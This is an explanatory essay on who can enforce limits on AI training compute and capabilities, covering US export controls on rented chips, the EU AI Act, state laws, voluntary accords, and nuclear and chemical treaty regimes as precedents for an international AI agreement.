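# Who may enforce limits on AI compute and capabilities, who is entitled to what, and how both are verified

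## What compute and capability agreements limit

Developers train an advanced AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the training data. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute, and "compute" also commonly refers to the chips themselves. Governments and researchers who want to restrain the most advanced models can try to limit either the compute used to train them or the capabilities the models have. Either kind of limit needs someone with the authority to stop violations, a record of who may hold chips or train a model, and a way for outsiders to check compliance with both the limit and the record.

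As of December 2026, no binding international agreement caps training compute. There are domestic laws, export controls, voluntary commitments and a spoken understanding between two presidents. There are also many more proposals and prototypes.

### Compute limits and capability limits

A compute limit restricts how much calculation may go into a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, describes one such proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues. Chips would carry a tamper-proof cap and halt a computation once it had used a fixed number of operations.

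A capability limit restricts what the finished model can do, however the developer built it. In late November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives (not the engineer cited above), wrote that Congress must "ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Like the pause button, this ban is not law, but it would apply whether a developer built the forbidden system on a few hundred chips or a million.

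People worry about what AI can do, so a limit on capability seems more direct than a limit on compute, but it is harder to apply. Somebody has to test the model, usually after it has been trained, and find abilities that the developer may not know about or may prefer to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. A regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts, in units that an engineer can count.

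Compute is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Ansari reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Models below the threshold also grow more capable, because better algorithms get more ability out of each operation and developers can improve a model with little additional compute by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or by distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs). Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also exclude more of the capable ones. There may be no good fixed value, which is a reason to include periodic review in any agreement that uses a compute threshold.

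### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform in training. The total over a training run measures its compute. For the common type of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

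That total falls just short of the best-known compute threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, but may continue training past the threshold. Because the Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, the two kinds of limit are harder to separate in legislation than in theory. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would raise the figure to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

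FLOP counts total operations, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used speed. It placed reporting duties on cloud providers hosting clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking between the machines. At full theoretical speed, which real training does not reach, such a cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

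US export rules measure the speed of individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits are in each number). A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is still 16,000, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. An export official can calculate TPP from a chip's data sheet, but not training compute, which depends on how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently.

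### A running case

The UN Scientific Advisory Board names renting computing capacity in another jurisdiction as a workaround for checks that depend on where chips are or where suppliers shipped them. For example, a company with a data centre outside the United States and China could buy several thousand US chips and rent them over the internet to an AI developer headquartered in China. The developer could then use the chips without anyone smuggling them or bringing them into China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted this kind of remote access, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

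An *entitlement* is a recorded permission to hold chips, use a stated amount of compute, run a training job, or receive a model or service. If a sale of chips needed an export licence, that licence entitles the operator to hold them. The licence may contain no term about what a tenant can run on the chips. A developer who rents them then has a valid rental contract but no entitlement under the regime.

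The *beneficiary* is the state, company or person that gets the use of the compute or model, whether or not the contract names it. Here the beneficiary is the developer, although the purchase order, customs form and electricity bill all name the operator. If the developer rents through a reseller, the rental contract may not name the developer either.

An *enforcer* has the authority to stop, penalise or physically prevent a violation. The Commerce Department can refuse the next licence and penalise the seller, but it cannot send officers into the data centre without the host government's consent. The host government can enter if its own law gives it grounds, but it may have no such law and may not want one, because it collects taxes from the data centre.

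A *verifier* checks claims about compliance and may have no power to punish anyone. An auditor who counts the chips in a data center is a verifier. The data center's operator is also a verifier when a rule requires it to establish who its customer is and what the customer will do with the machines, even though that customer pays the operator.

### Why regulators reach for compute

The usual argument for regulating compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. These terms fairly describe a large collection of chips, but they fit less well once the owner rents the chips out.

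Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs buildings, machinery and a lot of electricity. In the running case, an outsider could learn from utility records or infrared images that the data centre exists and is busy, but not whose job is running or what kind of job it is. Ansari points out that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

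Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object that a seller can decline to sell, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can make another. Chip manufacturing is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But the Chinese developer in the running case, excluded from buying chips, rented them instead.

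Exclusion also works only while the excluded party has no other supplier. "China makes chips too," Trump told reporters on 20 November, as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and he said China would make its own if the United States stopped selling. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the US chips available to them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both remarks can be true, and together they suggest that exclusion works now but will weaken over time. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about metering built into chips. By an estimate Ansari cites, it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread widely, and by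 then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

Compute can be measured in operations, chips and hours, but Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The operator in the running case knows how many chip-hours it sold, but if the developer splits its training between this data centre and another, neither operator knows the total.

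The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives two further reasons, that supply is concentrated and that frontier models require compute. The second matters more. If developers could reach the same capabilities with a hundredth of the compute, counting chips would be much less useful, even though it would be just as easy.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Proposals for checking chips and training runs borrow a few tools from cryptography. Each of them proves something narrow.

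A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of its training data without revealing the data. If the verifier later sees the data, it can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has swapped the file. A matching hash doesn't show that the file was an accurate record to begin with.

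A valid *digital signature* on a message shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly that message. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out a mathematically linked public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The message may still be false, and the signer may have stolen the key.

*Attestation* combines hashing and digital signatures. A remote party sends a device a fresh random number. The device hashes the software it has loaded, attaches the random number, and signs the result with its private key. The remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the device's owner from replaying an old answer.

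All this depends on the device computing the hash correctly and keeping its key secret. Designers rely on a *hardware root of trust* for both. This small part of the chip holds the key and the first instructions to run, and ordinary software cannot alter either. Every later check depends on it, so an attacker who opens the chip and extracts the key can sign any statement.

In the running case, a verifier in Washington could use attestation to confirm that a particular genuine chip is running approved software. The verifier could not use it to identify the developer, because nothing about the chip shows who is renting it. The assurance is also weaker against some opponents than others. Recent chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on data that each keeps secret from the other, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would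 withstand every state-level attacker.

### What exists in December 2026

The binding rules are national or, in the EU's case, regional. The EU has a training-compute threshold, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Under the US controls, Nvidia's H200 is the most capable chip that Chinese buyers can obtain with a licence. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. Ansari considers proposals for international agreements to be still conceptual or in early negotiation.

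The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but it limits neither compute nor capability. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that officials had just held talks on AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to continue what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, avoid misunderstandings, and compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging test methods could one day help the two sides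 agree on how to measure a capability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If that is right, the understanding limits how either country may use AI in military operations, but not which models it may train or how many chips it may use to train them.

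The public evidence for the agreement is thin, resting on one official's description on television. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the official's description. VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

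TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted on 28 November that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would first have to agree on which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the more awkward question of whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or a person must confirm each strike. In a narrower precedent, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. Counting chips would not help verify either commitment, because both depend on what happens inside a military command.

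Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use Britain's year in the role to win agreement on an AI safety "pact", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report of a Politico article. Few people know what form the pact would take, and he would need both Washington and Beijing to accept it. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

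## Who may enforce limits under domestic law

No treaty is in force, so anyone who wants to stop a chip sale or the release of a dangerous model has to turn to a national, state or EU authority. Each authority has only the powers its legislation provides, and that legislation was often written for other purposes. The US office with the most far-reaching powers relies on a statute about goods that cross borders, so lawyers disagree about whether it may regulate the rental of chips that do not cross a border.

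### Regulators and their powers

| Enforcer | Legal source | Whom it binds | What it can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone, in any country, who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled items | A licence before the transaction; records afterwards | Civil: $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison. Loss of export privileges |
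| European Commission | EU AI Act, Articles 88–93 and 101 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, access to the model, risk reduction, withdrawal from the market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models on more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A published safety framework; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
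| New York's attorney general | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, with several ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | A security assessment, a filing, explanations of data and algorithms | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |

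BIS is the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. Its statute covers foreigners as well as Americans, so a Malaysian company that resells an American AI chip may need permission from BIS. BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets, but it can cut off that company's supply by adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may sell specified goods without a licence. BIS's rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. In it, BIS threatens evaders with a place on that list and countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. The rule also lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

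The European Commission gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so the threshold mainly decides whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties, withholds documents, refuses access to the model, or ignores a request to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, but it cannot fine a provider merely for training a large model.

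The American states have much smaller penalties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum would be $600 million and California's would be $1 million per violation. California sets its standard in an unusual way. The developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the attorney general can sue it for not following the framework. No official approves the framework first, so a company that writes a cautious framework may expose itself to more liability than one that writes a vague framework. Developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no power to fine them. New York gives oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services but leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. Illinois' SB 315 addresses similar issues.

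These state laws have no federal counterpart. Members of both parties support bills that would make frontier developers adopt a risk framework, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but a Democratic Congress and a Republican president may not agree on a bill.

China's rules come closest to requiring permission for a model. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. But these rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not limit training.

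In the running case, a company outside both the United States and China rents US chips to a Chinese developer. Most of these enforcers have no role there, which leaves BIS and the host government. The European Commission would have a role only if the developer offered its model in the EU, and the Chinese government objects to the US restriction.

### The dispute over rented chips

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. Renting computing time may not involve any of the three, because the tenant sends data to the data centre and gets results back but never receives a chip. BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover such services. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, it reasoned that a company selling computing capacity sends its customer no goods, software or technology.

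The November rule requires a licence for chips bound for a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of computing power. It also applies when a data centre that already has its chips begins to serve such customers.

BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go, and BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore cannot buy the chips without a licence, so it would be inconsistent to let it rent the same chips there without one.

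BIS also argues from the wording of its regulations. Export law has long restricted shipments according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and the rule does the same for chips not yet shipped. For chips already delivered, BIS relies on the term "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations define to include a change of end use within a foreign country. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese tenant changes the use of its chips, so on BIS's reading it has transferred them, even though they have not moved.

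BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control remote access to chips through cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the statute. The bureau's support suggests that it lacks this authority now but does not prove it, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

The text of the 2018 Act is a more serious obstacle. Where Congress wanted export officials to control activities as well as items, it named the activities and covered only US persons. The named activities include work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and work for foreign military intelligence services. A Malaysian company that rents out computing time is not a US person, and commercial AI training is not on the list. BIS can reply that it is controlling the chip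 and not the rental service, so the definition of a transfer matters a great deal.

BIS seems to have a strong claim to authority over new shipments, since these involve an actual export and a known use. Its claim over chips already abroad is weaker, and it is weakest for data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule came out. These data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not specify which prohibition this licence would lift. A data centre that keeps serving the same tenant has not exported anything or changed the use of its chips.

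BIS also now reads the 2023 rule as having always covered some rentals of computing power. The rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether that included chips whose computing power someone would rent to such an entity. BIS says the rentals covered include those where a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. On this reading, an exporter that supplied a data centre in 2024, knowing that a Chinese tenant would use 60% of its computing power, would have needed a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared lawful. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule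 under this reading to report themselves.

BIS (2026) also said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale takes the wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. That may not matter in court, because the Commerce Department issued it, but BIS may enforce the rule with less conviction if others imposed it.

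A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A data centre operator would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority altogether, or wait for a penalty and contest it.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress could resolve much of the dispute by giving BIS the power outright. The AI Overwatch Act may do this, although it began as a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a version in December 2025 that would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other countries of concern. Congress would have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. This would give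 Congress information and time, but the president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a sale he wanted would take two-thirds of both chambers.

In early December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported on two provisions of the measure that negotiators had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. One would stop US companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H200, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers may currently purchase. The other provision is meant to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Both would restrict the administration without Congress having to vote on each sale.

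None of this is law yet. Eastland's unnamed sources said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose approval the negotiators needed, and that he had given it. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the odds look good. But a year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had persuaded legislators to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted them to remove this one too. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a defence bill that would protect US technology without harming the chip industry.

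Nvidia is in a weaker position this time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the scandal to the bipartisan push for tighter chip controls. It also reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, and that many have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip sales. If negotiators stripped the measure from this bill, its supporters would have a good chance of reviving it.

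Enactment would give BIS's rule a firmer legal basis in future but would do little to support BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. A company accused of an earlier violation could cite the new statute as evidence that the old statute had not covered rentals. The same defence package includes the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips after export.

### Whether export controls already license models

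In January 2025, US export controls were, on paper, partly a licensing regime for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, but not to train the model.

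BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and said in its November 2026 rule that it had never done so. The November rule formally removed the licence requirement for weights and a related provision that extended US control to weights produced abroad with US technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule did not replace either one.

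The remaining licences cover chips, servers and related software and technology, but some of them depend on what a customer does with a model. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that a supplier can need a licence when a data centre's customer uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. BIS also exempts data centres that provide the computing power only for recommending products or content, as online shops do, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Officials therefore, in effect, consider the kind of model when they decide who needs a licence for hardware.

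BIS can also attach conditions to the hardware. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The KYC condition gives BIS some control over who rents computing power from the recipient, but none over how capable their models are.

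Based on the official documents, the United States licenses the supply of chips abroad and, more recently, some uses of them, rather than models themselves. A system for licensing models would probably cover the United States, where so many of the leading ones are trained, but a company that trains a model in Virginia needs no export licence for the training, even at 10²⁷ FLOP. A Chinese company that rents the chips there doesn't need one either, at least under the text of the November rule. National Law Review notes that chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to them.

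### The White House Accord and foreign-investment agreements

Some private actors can see more of what happens inside an AI company than any regulator can, but they have no government authority. Their access comes from a promise or a contract, and the company can often revoke it.

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In it, the companies state that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that these include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might find that a company had ignored its own controls and tell the board, but nothing in the Accord would let the auditor stop a training run or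 fine anyone.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with agreements negotiated by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), where its author used to work. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. It can clear a deal on conditions, such as keeping the foreign owner out of certain systems and having an outside monitor check that this happens. The law requires these mitigation agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. According to the author, government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. In the Accord, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices.

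To make the Accord enforceable like a CFIUS agreement, Congress would have to create either a federal approval that AI developers need or a direct penalty for breaking the Accord. Stronger verbs would not be enough. CFIUS can get companies to accept conditions because they cannot safely close a deal without its clearance, and the president can block the deal. If they break the agreement, CFIUS can fine them up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaches of an agreement connected with its merger with Sprint. The White House has no comparable approval to withhold from an AI developer, because no federal law requires the developer to ask before it trains or releases a model.

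California offers a partial substitute. If a signatory wrote the Accord's outside audit into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, and then skipped the audit, the state's attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty would still be $1 million per violation, and the company could avoid this risk by leaving the audit out of the framework.

### Evaluators, cloud providers and whistleblowers

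Embedded evaluators would have closer access than auditors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could learn of a dangerous result months before the public did, if capability tests detected it. The evaluator could then warn the company and, if their contract allowed it, the government or the public, but the company would remain free to continue.

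The EU AI Act shows how a legislature could give the same people more authority. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. An expert could run the same tests under either arrangement, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its turnover.

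Cloud providers can enforce limits by cutting off customers. In the running case, the data centre operator could disconnect the Chinese developer within minutes, faster than any official could act, if the rental contract allowed it. But it would lose a paying customer, so it has little reason to look for violations unless somebody can punish it for missing them. BIS now claims the power to do so. WilmerHale explains that the November rule applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the chips, even an operator that took no part in importing them, and makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. The operator therefore has a legal duty to check for violations, but still has a commercial reason to do it badly.

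Employees may know things that an operator conceals. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would pay people to report illegal chip exports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes its terms. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of enactment, and a report that officials found credible would trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. A whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. Employers could not dismiss or harass people for lawful reports. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed the House's approval and the president's signature.

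The bill would give a whistleblower more influence than an auditor has under the Accord, because a credible report would require BIS to investigate. BIS would still decide which reports were credible and what penalty to seek. The reward depends on fines that the government collects. An employee of a large American server company could expect BIS to collect the fine, but someone who exposed a bigger scheme at a shell company in Singapore might receive nothing if the owners closed the company before paying.

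## Who may enforce limits between states

A regulator can fine a company because courts and police can enforce the fine, but governments have no such authority above them. When one government breaks a treaty, the others have to notice, investigate, agree on what happened and decide how to respond, and at each step the accused government and its allies can try to stop them.

No international body has these powers over AI, but two bodies have long held some of them over other dangerous technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drew on both regimes for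 a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect such systems to cause human extinction. The three arrangements assign the steps differently:

| Step | IAEA (in force) | OPCW (in force) | MIRI draft (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Inspectors report to the Director General; states pass on intelligence | Any member state can accuse another | Any party can raise a concern; whistleblowers can report |
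| Ordering an inspection | The agency, under its agreement with the state | Any member state can demand one, unless the Executive Council stops it | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Finding a violation | The 35-member Board of Governors | The Executive Council and the conference of all members | The United States and China, apparently by consensus |
| Acting on it | The UN Security Council and individual states | The conference can suspend a member's rights and recommend sanctions; the Security Council can go further | The two governments can demand chips or call for sanctions; any party can take "Protective Actions" |

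### The nuclear and chemical regimes

The IAEA's statute requires non-compliance to be reported, but the agency's Board of Governors decides for itself whether a state has failed to comply. As Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the state to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Before the Board makes a finding, the agency has several opportunities to ask the state for clarification, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute.

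The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself and only supplies information to the Security Council and to member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise military action. Each member state has to carry out the sanctions under its own law, so national officials, such as those at BIS, eventually have to act on the international finding.

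Inspections are much harder to stop under the chemical weapons regime. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state cannot refuse and which can begin within 12 hours of notification. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The OPCW has less power to respond when a state violates the Convention. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons and did not comply with the investigations. In April 2021 the members suspended its rights and privileges in the organisation, a mild punishment for a government fighting a civil war. Stronger measures required the approval of the Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria. Wasil and colleagues considered the case largely unresolved in 2024.

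### Iran

Iran's case has lasted more than two decades. In 2002 an opposition group exposed secret parts of the country's nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors then found violations. The IAEA's Board declared Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as MyJoyOnline notes. The Council imposed sanctions, and years of negotiation led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept to the deal for a while after the United States, one of the deal's enforcers, withdrew in 2018, but complied less as American sanctions tightened.

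The next attempt went worse. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran non-compliant. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Board did not refer the case to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. By then, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026), a war between the United States and Iran was more than six months old. Israel might well have attacked without the finding, but two governments had used force some 15 months before the Security Council, the only body that could authorise it, received the case.

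In 2025, the Board found that Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, but did not claim that Iran had built a bomb. In the text quoted by Saudi Gazette, the Board complained that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. An AI treaty body would probably have to work with similar evidence, since it is more likely to find that a government won't answer questions about a large building than to catch a forbidden training run in progress.

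The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal foresaw that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they included a "snapback" clause. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* describes it as a way to restore the old UN sanctions automatically if Iran broke the deal. Britain, France and Germany say they activated the clause in 2025. Russia and China say the three countries had no right to, and that the UN resolution behind the deal expired that October. Governments now disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

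Even sanctions that are not vetoed need someone to watch for breaches. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend the mandate of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on Iran, with 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of*, 2026). The American ambassador responded that his government would set up a monitoring panel outside the Council (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Such a panel could publish its findings, but governments that consider the sanctions void would have little reason to act on them.

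Russia and China could keep the Council from acting on the IAEA's referral, but not from discussing it. The hardline Iranian daily Kayhan reports in *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران* (2026) that they objected on 27 October to holding a meeting and lost by the same 11 votes to two, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

The bombing also made verification harder. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one of these sites but does not know how much survived overall. Inspectors might have lost some access even without the strikes, because Iran had already been withholding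 information.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft would cap the size of training runs and restrict some AI research until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They offer the text as an example of what governments could sign if they came to share MIRI's view of the danger.

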